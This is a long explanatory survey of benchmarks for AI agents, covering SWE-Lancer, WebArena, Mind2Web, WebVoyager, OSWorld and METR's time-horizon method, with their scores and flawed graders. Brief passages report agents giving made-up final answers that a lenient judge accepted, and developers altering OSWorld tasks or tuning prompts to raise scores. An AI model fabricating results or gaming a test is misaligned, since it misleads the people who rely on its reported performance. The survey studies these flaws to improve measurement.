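In February 2025, OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a suite of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of about $1 million. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the suite has two parts. In the first, the agent writes code for jobs that range from small bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000. The grader runs the whole program through tests that experienced engineers had checked three times. In the second, the agent acts as a manager choosing among technical proposals, and the grader compares its choice with the original manager's.

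Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and chose correctly in 44.9% of the management tasks. Its successes were worth about $403,000. Its coding score was roughly half the 49% that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached on SWE-bench Verified a few months earlier. The suites use different projects, tests and scaffolds, so the gap has no single explanation, but it suggests that success on small repairs in popular Python projects did not fully carry over to paid work.

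The dollar figure is less certain than the success rates appear to be. In July 2025, OpenAI corrected several problems that had affected the earnings results. It also removed the test's need for an internet connection, a main reason scores had varied between runs.

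## Agents using websites and desktop software, 2023 to 2026

Websites and desktop programs are harder for agents than software repair, which involves mostly text, because developers design them for people who look at a screen and use a mouse. GPT-4 completed 14% of the tasks in WebArena, the best-known test on websites. In early 2024, the best model completed 12% of the tasks in OSWorld, a similar test for desktop software. By mid-2026, the best reported score on WebArena was 76%, compared with 78% for people. The best reported score on a repaired version of OSWorld was 90%, while people had scored 72% on the original. Some scores reported during this period were misleading, and both tests contain faulty tasks.

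### How WebArena works

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum with 127,390 Reddit posts, a GitLab server for software projects, and the administration pages of an online store. The agent can also use a map, an offline copy of Wikipedia, a calculator and a notepad. Testers run everything on their own machines, so the pages stay the same from one test to the next, and no site blocks the agent as a suspected bot. The agent is already logged in as a user with a history, such as a customer with more than 35 past orders.

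At each step, the agent can receive a screenshot, the page's HTML or its accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's buttons, links and text. The first agents used the accessibility tree, which numbers every element, so an agent might write "click [1582]" to press "Add to Cart". An agent can take up to 30 actions.

In one of the 812 tasks, the agent must post a question on a forum about whether the user needs a car in NYC. It has to find a suitable section, open the form for new posts, write the question and submit it. The grader then looks up the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc", the New York section, and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

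The grader checks wording strictly but meaning only loosely. It would fail an agent that asked "Is a car necessary in New York?" in the right section, but pass one that posted an advertisement for "a car in NYC".

When a task calls for an answer, the grader compares the agent's reply with a stored one. Depending on the task, the reply must match exactly, contain certain words, or be judged by GPT-4 to mean the same thing. For impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, the correct reply is "N/A". The longest tasks span several sites. In one, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plans a short route between them on the map, and writes the route into a file on GitLab.

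Five computer science students tried one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 78.24% of the tasks and took 110 seconds per task on average. About half of their failures came from misreading the task or leaving it incomplete, for example by giving a customer's name without the email address.

GPT-4 scored 14.41%. It scored 11.70% when the prompt included a sentence telling it to stop if a task seemed impossible, because it then wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

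### What raised the WebArena scores

The table gives selected results from a list kept by Steel.dev, along with the first GPT-4 score and the newest high score, from *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Agent | Known components | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Step-by-step reasoning over the accessibility tree | 14.4% |
| August 2024 | Jace AWA-1.5 | Undisclosed models, own page processing | 57.1% |
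| October 2024 | AgentOccam-Judge | GPT-4 Turbo, which also judges candidate actions | 45.7% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | GPT-4o's vision with further training | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | Undisclosed models | 61.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a tool that locates items on the screen | 68.0% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro for planning and a trained vision model for locating items | 71.6% |
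| May 2026 | cotomi Act | Compact page descriptions and a choice among candidate actions | 75.7% |

Better scaffolds probably explain most of the early rise. AgentOccam-Judge scored three times as high as the original GPT-4 agent while running on GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model. Stronger models mattered more later. In December 2025, one scaffold reached 54.6% with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and another reached 71.2% with GPT-5. Because the scaffolds differed, the model may not account for the whole gap.

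Oyamada and colleagues measured how much an agent's score depends on the way a page is described to it. They ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, three times on each of 82 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena. The agent scored 40.6% when it was given the full accessibility tree at every step. Adding short sentences about what had changed since the last action, such as the appearance of a "Submit" button, let the agent see whether its click had worked and raised the score to 53.3%.

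cotomi Act also replaced old pages in the agent's history with descriptions of the changes, which cut the text per step from 23,900 to 6,300 tokens while accuracy stayed about the same. Planning and picking among several candidate actions added less, together raising its score on the full suite from 74.4% to 75.7%.

The effects of vision and training are harder to separate. OpenAI built Operator on GPT-4o's ability to read images, then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Operator scored 58.1%, slightly above the best earlier score on Steel.dev's list, but that result reflects both components together. Several later agents combined a general model with a second one that finds the right place to click, which suggests that reading the screen was still a weakness.

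Some of the gains were specific to the test. According to Oyamada and colleagues, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent all used prompts with advice about WebArena's sites. cotomi Act received only hints about the format of answers. *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent* (Marreed, Oved and colleagues, 2025) attributes CUGA's score to repeated testing, analysis and refinement. An agent refined on the same few websites may do worse on others.

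Oyamada and colleagues report that cotomi Act scored 80.4% on the tasks that people had tried, compared with 78.2% for people. (They count 179 such tasks, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe 170.) With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Three annotators checked every automatic verdict on cotomi Act's runs, which makes its score more accurate but harder to compare with scores from the automatic grader alone. The next-highest score, 74.3% for WebTactix, leaves out 13 tasks, and counting them as failures would lower it to 73.2%.

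Recent models can still score low. Gan, He and colleagues (*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions. The official grader passed 26% to 31% of the runs. In the 102 runs that truly failed under the best set-up, the agent often scrolled up and down in loops, stopped exploring too early or left forms unfinished. These failures resemble those of 2023, though the tight action limit and the scaffold probably contributed.

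### WebArena's grader and its corrected version

Gan and colleagues reviewed the runs that WebArena's grader had failed and found that it had wrongly failed 5.5% to 8.5% of all tasks. Some answers were right but in the wrong format, and sometimes the grader did not detect a successful change to the website. The reviewers checked only failed runs, so their corrections could only raise the score.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, report larger grading errors in a collection of agent runs that people had also judged. On WebArena tasks, people accepted 55.1% of the runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the official rules accepted 30.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%. Even among the runs that the rules accepted, people judged only 79% successful. An agent's WebArena score therefore depends partly on how well its developers have learned what the rules accept.

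Researchers at ServiceNow, a business software company, released a corrected version of WebArena. *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks that clarified vague instructions and repaired faulty checks. The new grader no longer just searches for a piece of text; it recognises different ways of writing the same date or number, requires answers in a fixed format, and checks a site's database when a task should have changed it. For the one agent tested, these repairs reduced false failures by about 11%. The paper also proposes a hard subset of 137 tasks. This subset had grown to 258 tasks in the released software, ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*.

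Even a suite with its own websites can become harder to run over time. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the corrected tasks, because its researchers could no longer download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 needed. Changes in one task can also affect the next unless testers reset the sites. Zhou and colleagues provided a way to reset them but thought many tasks would not need it.

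### Recorded steps, images, live sites and hidden answers

Mind2Web, also from 2023, uses recordings of people doing tasks on real websites. It has over 2,000 tasks from 137 sites, according to *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025). The agent sees saved pages and must predict the person's next action. This makes testing cheap and repeatable, but an action that differs from the person's counts as a mistake even if it would have worked. The agent also cannot recover from an error, because the saved pages do not respond to its actions.

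VisualWebArena uses copied websites, as WebArena does, but its tasks require the agent to understand images. In one task, the agent must find the comments on a particular picture. *VisualWebArena* (2024) reports that seven college students completed 88.7% of a sample of 230 tasks. They often failed when a task required a long search, and some gave up after five to ten minutes. An agent could therefore exceed the human score on such tasks by being more patient, without being better at understanding images. GPT-4o was far from the human score. In Xue and colleagues' comparison, people judged 35.9% of its VisualWebArena runs successful, and 17.4% were successful under the official rules.

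WebVoyager sends agents to 15 live websites, and a language model judges the results from screenshots and the agent's final answer. This avoids the work of copying sites and writing a separate check for each task. But the sites change, and the judge can make mistakes.

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the open web. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check, so the grader doesn't need to know how the agent found them. The test involves little form-filling or other interaction with websites, so it is closer to research than to running errands online. A table in R&D World (2026) gives single-agent scores of 84% to 88% for leading models in June 2026, and 93.3% for a system of several agents.

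### Why WebVoyager scores were too high

By early 2025, developers of several agents had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues suspected that the test was too easy, so they built a simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer, without using the website any further. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

WebVoyager's task design helps explain this result. Its developers had asked a language model to produce variations on existing tasks, and many of the variations required little navigation. An agent could therefore score well without being able to apply filters, fill in forms or recover from a mistake.

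WebVoyager's judging method was also unreliable. When Xue and colleagues tested it on new runs with GPT-4o as the judge, its verdicts matched human judgments on about 74% of the runs. A common reason for false successes was that the judge accepted final answers the agent had made up. Long runs also produced more screenshots than the judge could handle well.

To get a better estimate, Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They first checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They kept 167 tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from another version of Mind2Web, and wrote 75 new ones. The simple search agent succeeded on only 22% of a sample of these tasks, and on 3% of the hardest ones.

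Xue and colleagues then tested six agents. Each agent started on the relevant website, with instructions not to use Google. At least two people judged every run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

| Agent | Success rate on Online-Mind2Web, judged by people |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
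| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Browser Use, whose developers had reported nearly 90% on WebVoyager, did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The four lowest scores are within 3 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the test does not show which of these four agents is best, but all four scored clearly below the top two.

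Operator applied filters more effectively than the other agents and often went back to check whether it had met all the requirements. Still, 57.7% of its errors involved filtering or sorting, often because it overlooked a limit on price or date. It took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones. The two leading agents, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator, completed 90.4% and 83.1% of easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer. Across all six agents, the average success rate was 31.6 percentage points lower on medium tasks than on easy ones, and another 15.4 points lower on hard tasks.

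Online-Mind2Web has harder tasks than WebVoyager, rules out a useful shortcut and uses stricter judges. The comparison does not separate these effects, so it does not show that a third of WebVoyager's reported successes were false. Agents did improve, since Operator scored twice as high as SeeAct, but the belief that they could already do most of what people do on the web was an illusion. Online-Mind2Web may itself somewhat overstate agents' abilities, because Xue and colleagues excluded websites with strong protection against bots.

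People cannot judge thousands of runs, so the same paper introduced an automatic judge called WebJudge. It lists a task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. It ignores the agent's final answer, so invented claims there cannot affect the verdict. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7% of runs when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. With GPT-4o, it gave Operator a success rate of 71.8%, about 10 points higher than human judges did.

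In October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues reported Online-Mind2Web results for 22 combinations of model and scaffold. GPT-5 with SeeAct scored highest, at 42.3%. That is higher than SeeAct's earlier 30.7% but well below Operator's score from the spring. Operator probably did better because OpenAI had trained it to use a computer, while the two scaffolds tested, SeeAct and Browser Use, are general-purpose. WebVoyager scores kept rising in the same period, and *Surfer 2* (2025) reports 97.1% for its agent, which leaves little room for further improvement on that benchmark.

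### OSWorld and the first desktop agents

*OSWorld* (2024) tested agents on a whole computer instead of only a browser. The agent controls a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs real programs such as a spreadsheet, an image editor and a web browser. The suite has 369 tasks, though most testers leave out eight that need Google Drive. In one of the 369 tasks, a presentation is already open and the agent is told, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

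The agent sees the screen and replies with short pieces of code that move the mouse or press keys. When it finishes, a program checks whether the computer is in the required state. According to Epoch AI, half of the tasks need six actions or fewer, and 12% need more than 20. About a third involve more than one application, and about 8% are deliberately impossible.

College students completed 72.36% of the *OSWorld* tasks, typically in about two minutes each, while the best model completed 12.24%. *OSWorld* attributes the models' low scores mainly to trouble finding the right place to click and a lack of knowledge about how the programs work.

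In October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first Claude model trained to use a computer. It scored 22.0%, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended*. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. OpenAI's computer-use model for developers scored 31.3% in a later test on repaired tasks.

### Repairs to OSWorld

XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, repaired the suite in July 2025. About ten people spent roughly two months on some 300 reported problems, according to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The group had already spent more than 400 hours checking the original release.

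Many of the problems arose because websites had changed their layout, removed features or started blocking bots. Others came from the way tasks were set up. One task asks the agent to paste an image at the cursor's position, and a script was supposed to move the cursor to the ninth line beforehand. If the word processor loaded slowly, the script ran too early and left the cursor in the wrong place.

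The graders had also rejected solutions their writers had not thought of. For example, the writers had marked a request to change a code editor's background as impossible, but agents found an extension that could do it. XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders rather than the instructions, to keep new scores as comparable as possible with old ones.

Some developers had changed the tasks, in some cases to get higher scores, so XLANG Lab began running agents on its own systems and publishing verified results. The table shows some of these results, taken from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official list.

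| Date | Agent | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o3 | Model alone | 23.0% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI computer-use-preview | Model alone | 31.3% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Model alone | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | Scaffold that can also run code | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model alone | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Best of ten attempts, can run code | 72.6% |
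| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Model alone | 73.1% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | Scaffold that can also run code | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Model alone | 86.0% |

Here "model alone" means that the model worked through the screen, mouse and keyboard, without a separate channel for running code.

Scaffolds raised scores substantially in 2025. o3 scored 23.0% on its own and 51.0% with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate items on the screen. Another scaffold, Agent S2.5, raised o3's score to 56.0%. These results support the view that o3 often chose the right action but failed to locate where to click. Later models needed less help, and Claude Fable 5 without a scaffold outperformed nearly all the scaffolded systems on the list.

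Scores also depend on how many steps an agent is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing beyond 50 steps, so the newer model seems better at using extra steps.

### Passing the human baseline

In December 2025, Agent S3 scored 72.6%, the first verified score above the human baseline of 72.36%, which was set by students. The difference was about one task. Agent S3 tried each task ten times and submitted the most promising attempt. With a single attempt, it scored 66.0%. Repeated attempts are easy on a virtual machine, which testers can reset, but much harder on a real computer, where some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

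Agents passed the baseline with a single attempt in 2026. A Lenovo agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 reached 74.5% in February. H Company's Holo3 (80.4%) and Kimi K2.6 (73.1%), both working only through the screen, passed it in April. LLM Stats lists 75.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. By the summer, the best agents were 14 to 18 points ahead of the baseline, far more than chance could explain.

The human baseline is less reliable. The students attempted the original tasks, including those XLANG Lab later repaired, and would probably have scored higher on the new version. Some were also unfamiliar with the software. The comparison shows that agents can complete these short tasks more often than students new to the programs, but it is weak evidence of how agents compare with experienced office workers.

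### What OSWorld measures

Epoch AI examined every task in OSWorld in 2025 and found that many did not require the skill the suite appears to test, which is using a graphical interface. An agent could complete about 15% of the tasks using only terminal commands. In another 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. In one task, the agent must fill blank spreadsheet cells with the value above, which takes a few lines of code.

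A rising score may therefore partly reflect better programming by the agents. This is true even of agents whose scaffold has no separate tool for running code. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4, in such a scaffold, downloading packages for editing spreadsheets. The method is irrelevant to someone who only wants the spreadsheet filled in, but it matters for predicting how the agent would do in a program it can control only through the screen.

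Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors after the July repairs. One grader had the wrong answer to a calculation. In another task, the agent is told to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, but the grader would accept 10%, which makes the cells unreadable. The grader for a rental car task accepts only noon as the pick-up time, though the instruction doesn't specify a time.

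Many other instructions were vague without being clearly wrong. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about a request to "align" text boxes on a set of slides, which could mean moving the boxes or the text inside them. On such tasks, an agent that can use the program perfectly may still fail by guessing the wrong meaning.

Comparisons over time are also uncertain. XLANG Lab repaired many graders and some instructions in July 2025, then changed about 10% of the instructions in the following months. Roughly 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change. The rise from 12% in 2024 to 61% in August 2025 therefore reflects both better agents and a better test. The later rise is stronger evidence that agents improved, because it continued on the repaired version, from 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 a year later. If about a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, the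 top score of 90.2% is close to the highest an agent could be expected to reach by doing the tasks correctly.

### Harder versions in 2026

Newer versions of both suites leave agents more room to improve. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks for 20 copied or imitated web applications, including email, accounting and design tools. About a third of the tasks involve more than one application, and 79 require the agent to understand audio or video. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The two best agents in November 2026, running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each scored 62.3%.

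*OSWorld2.0* replaces two-minute tasks with 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI, the grader checks many points in each workflow, and testers report both the average share of points passed and the share of workflows in which every point passed. Steel.dev lists a run in which Claude Opus 5 passed 68% of the points on average but completed 31% of the workflows in full. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% by September 2026, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026).

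## Measuring tasks by human working time, 2024 to March 2025

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and IBM's CUGA agent scored 61.7% on WebArena. The scores are nearly equal, but WebArena's tasks take people much less time, so the two agents may not have been equally capable.

Most suites also cover too narrow a range of difficulty to compare models released years apart, because the older models score near zero or the newer ones score near the maximum. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a common scale based on how long tasks take people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that they predict the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

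METR's announcement of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explains why human time might be a good measure of difficulty. Agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to complete many steps in a row, and longer tasks usually have more steps. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had proposed a similar scale in 2023. Kwa and colleagues applied the idea to 170 tasks from the RE-Bench, HCAST and SWAA suites.

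### RE-Bench

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare agents with human experts on AI research. It has seven environments, each a research problem that should take an expert about eight hours.

| Environment | Problem | Score based on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a training script without changing its behaviour | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast graphics-chip code that computes running totals | Running time |
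| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled | The model's error on a text test |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller ones | Error with those settings, and accuracy of the prediction |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-predicting model without using division or exponentiation | The model's error on a text test |
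| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, old model to be a good chatbot | Share of comparisons won, as judged by another model |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

Whether AI systems or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. *Technical Performance*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the top AI systems scored four times as high as the experts with a two-hour limit, but half as high with 32 hours. The agents made fast early progress but gained less from extra time. The human scores may be somewhat inflated because the experts could use AI tools.

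To turn scores into passes and failures, Kwa and colleagues treated each environment as an eight-hour task and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the models released by March 2025, but it passed only 11% of the time. Despite their early lead over people, agents could rarely match an expert's full day of work. Agents later caught up in several environments. In early 2026, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run in three of them and 86% of runs in a fourth.

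### HCAST and the people METR timed

HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, supplied most of the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 97 tasks, a few of them from other sources, in 46 families of similar tasks. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and range from about one minute to 30 hours. METR mostly aimed to make the tasks realistic rather than as hard as possible for people or AI. They require an agent only to type commands and edit text.

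- Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about 1 minute.
- Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes.
- Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes.
- Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, by writing code for a graphics chip, takes 8 hours.

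METR recorded the screens and voices of the professionals who attempted these tasks to prevent cheating. It paid them bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They had no successful attempt for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated those tasks' times themselves, partly by comparison with similar tasks.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* questions the reliability of these times. People could drop a task when they were stuck, METR mostly cut them off at eight hours, and only successful attempts counted toward the recorded time. If most people would need 12 hours for a task, its recorded time would come from the few who finished much sooner.

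Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded times for longer tasks may be too short, and the agents' horizons therefore too low, because people often succeeded at these tasks less than half the time. But METR argued in 2026 that random error probably made many of the longest recorded times too long. The times for short tasks are more clearly flawed. When METR staff watched 50 recordings, they saw people spend between a quarter and three-quarters of a 5-to-15-minute task reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

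### SWAA and older models

Even the shortest HCAST tasks, which take a person about a minute, were too long for GPT-3. To measure older models, METR staff wrote 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model must choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the right choice is "credentials.txt". In others, it must send an alert to the right team, complete one word of code or do simple arithmetic.

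METR employees timed themselves on these tasks with a special web application, because the usual set-up adds several seconds of delay. The task writers did not run any models on the tasks during writing, so they could not choose tasks that favoured a particular result. They later dropped five tasks that more than one person had failed.

GPT-3 completed 65% of the SWAA tasks and none of the HCAST tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 100% of the SWAA tasks and 58% of the HCAST tasks. SWAA tasks require a single answer and no tools, so they do not test a model as an agent. The early part of METR's trend therefore shows how well models could do small pieces of software work, and only the later part shows how well they could complete tasks with many steps.

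### From test runs to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues calculated the time horizons in five steps:

1. Each model attempted each task about eight times. Most models used the same simple scaffold, which let them run Python code and shell commands. The o1 models used a different one because they had trouble with tools.
2. Every run became a pass or a fail. Tasks with a numerical score got a pass mark based on human performance.
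3. Each task received a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single task, not 16 times as much.
4. For each model, a logistic curve described how the chance of success falls as the human completion time rises. The model's time horizon is the point where this curve crosses 50%.
5. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates, gave the doubling time.

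The pass mark matters most on hard tasks, because an agent that completes half of one gets no credit. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. They think this overstates its ability, since earning half the points is usually easier than matching a person in half of its attempts.

The formula for the curve is

predicted success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

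where t is the task's human completion time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so the predicted success rate is 1/2 whatever the slope. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best match the model's passes and fails. (METR's original version also favoured shallow slopes slightly, which it corrected in 2026.)

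Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. For a 15-minute task, t/h is 0.25, and the predicted success rate is 1/1.25, or 80%. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. For a four-hour task, t/h is 4, and the predicted success rate is 1/5, or 20%.

For a slope of β, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A shallower slope widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The table shows this for three models that all have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

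| Slope β | 80% horizon | Predicted success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes | 6% |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 0.5 | 3.75 minutes | 33% |

The model with the shallowest slope is the least reliable on short tasks but the most likely to complete a long one. Failing a few very easy tasks can flatten a model's curve and considerably lower its 80% horizon.

### A doubling every seven months

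The time a task takes people predicted the models' success well. In a regression, the logarithm of that time explained about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. METR found that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. Tasks of the same length still varied in difficulty, and different models tended to fail at the same ones.

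Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon of the models in the March 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues put it at around 50 minutes in their abstract and 59 minutes in their detailed results. Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, close to the worked example. (The later conference version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), added o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes.)

From GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, which is equivalent to growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the doubling time for 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift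 all the horizons in the same direction.

The 80% horizon doubled almost as fast as the 50% horizon, every 213 days, but was on average about a fifth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about a quarter as long, a gap of two doublings. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) concludes that, if the trend holds, agents should be able to complete tasks with 80% reliability about 14 months after they can complete them half the time.

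Progress may have been faster after 2023. Leaving out the SWAA tasks and all models from before 2023 gave a doubling time of 191 days, which is within the margin of error of the longer trend. With models from 2024 alone, it was 104 days. That estimate uses very few models, and Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that the faster rate was due to chance. They used the longer trend to forecast when agents would manage month-long tasks.

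Part of the improvement came from agents getting stuck less often. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause and found that GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early or submitted unchecked work in 16 of its failed runs, twice as many as GPT-4. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so it was not necessarily more careless.

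### Messier tasks

Real-world work often involves unclear goals, changing conditions or mistakes that cannot be undone. To see whether the trend also held for such work, METR staff and contractors scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness". Each task got one point for each of 16 features it had, such as using up a limited resource, involving an opponent, or giving the agent no way to check its answer.

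Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks predicted, with each extra point of messiness lowering success by about 8%. But agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from early 2023 to 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

This is only modest evidence about real work, because even the messier half of the tasks was fairly clean. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

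It is also hard to predict what will make a task harder for an agent. METR changed a task that involves finding a fact in a set of documents by giving the files meaningless names and removing the name of the relevant report from the instructions. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

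### SWE-bench Verified and METR's own software

Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, using published results and developers' estimates of how long each fix would take.

| Model | 50% horizon on METR's tasks | 50% horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
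| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

The horizons on SWE-bench Verified also grew exponentially, but with a doubling time of about 70 days. Part of the difference probably comes from the developers' time estimates, which were for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. That familiarity saves a large share of the time on a short fix but a small share on a long one.

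Kwa and colleagues counted every fix rated at under 15 minutes as taking 3.9 minutes. METR timed four of these fixes, and their geometric mean was 33 minutes. Weaker models mostly solved these easy problems, so their estimated horizons were too short, which made progress look faster. The check supports exponential growth but is weak evidence of its exact speed.

METR also tested three models on five issues from its own software, which could not have been in the models' training data. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix them. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents did about as well as their time horizons predicted based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted based on the maintainers' times. Five issues are weak evidence, but the result fits METR's view that the human times it measures are those of newcomers.

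### What a time horizon does not mean

A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run before it fails. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR. More than 80% of the successful runs in the March 2025 paper cost less than a tenth of what a Google engineer would have earned for the same work, at about $144 an hour.

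A 60-minute horizon also does not mean that an agent can be trusted with one-hour tasks. In the worked example, which illustrates the formula and is not a measurement, the agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

People did not complete every task either. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the professionals they had timed, the human horizon was about 90 minutes, although METR had paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this estimate is too low because the bonuses encouraged people to drop a difficult task and start another. It would therefore be wrong to say that an agent with a 90-minute horizon is as capable as these professionals.

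The length of a task also depends on whether the work can be divided. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

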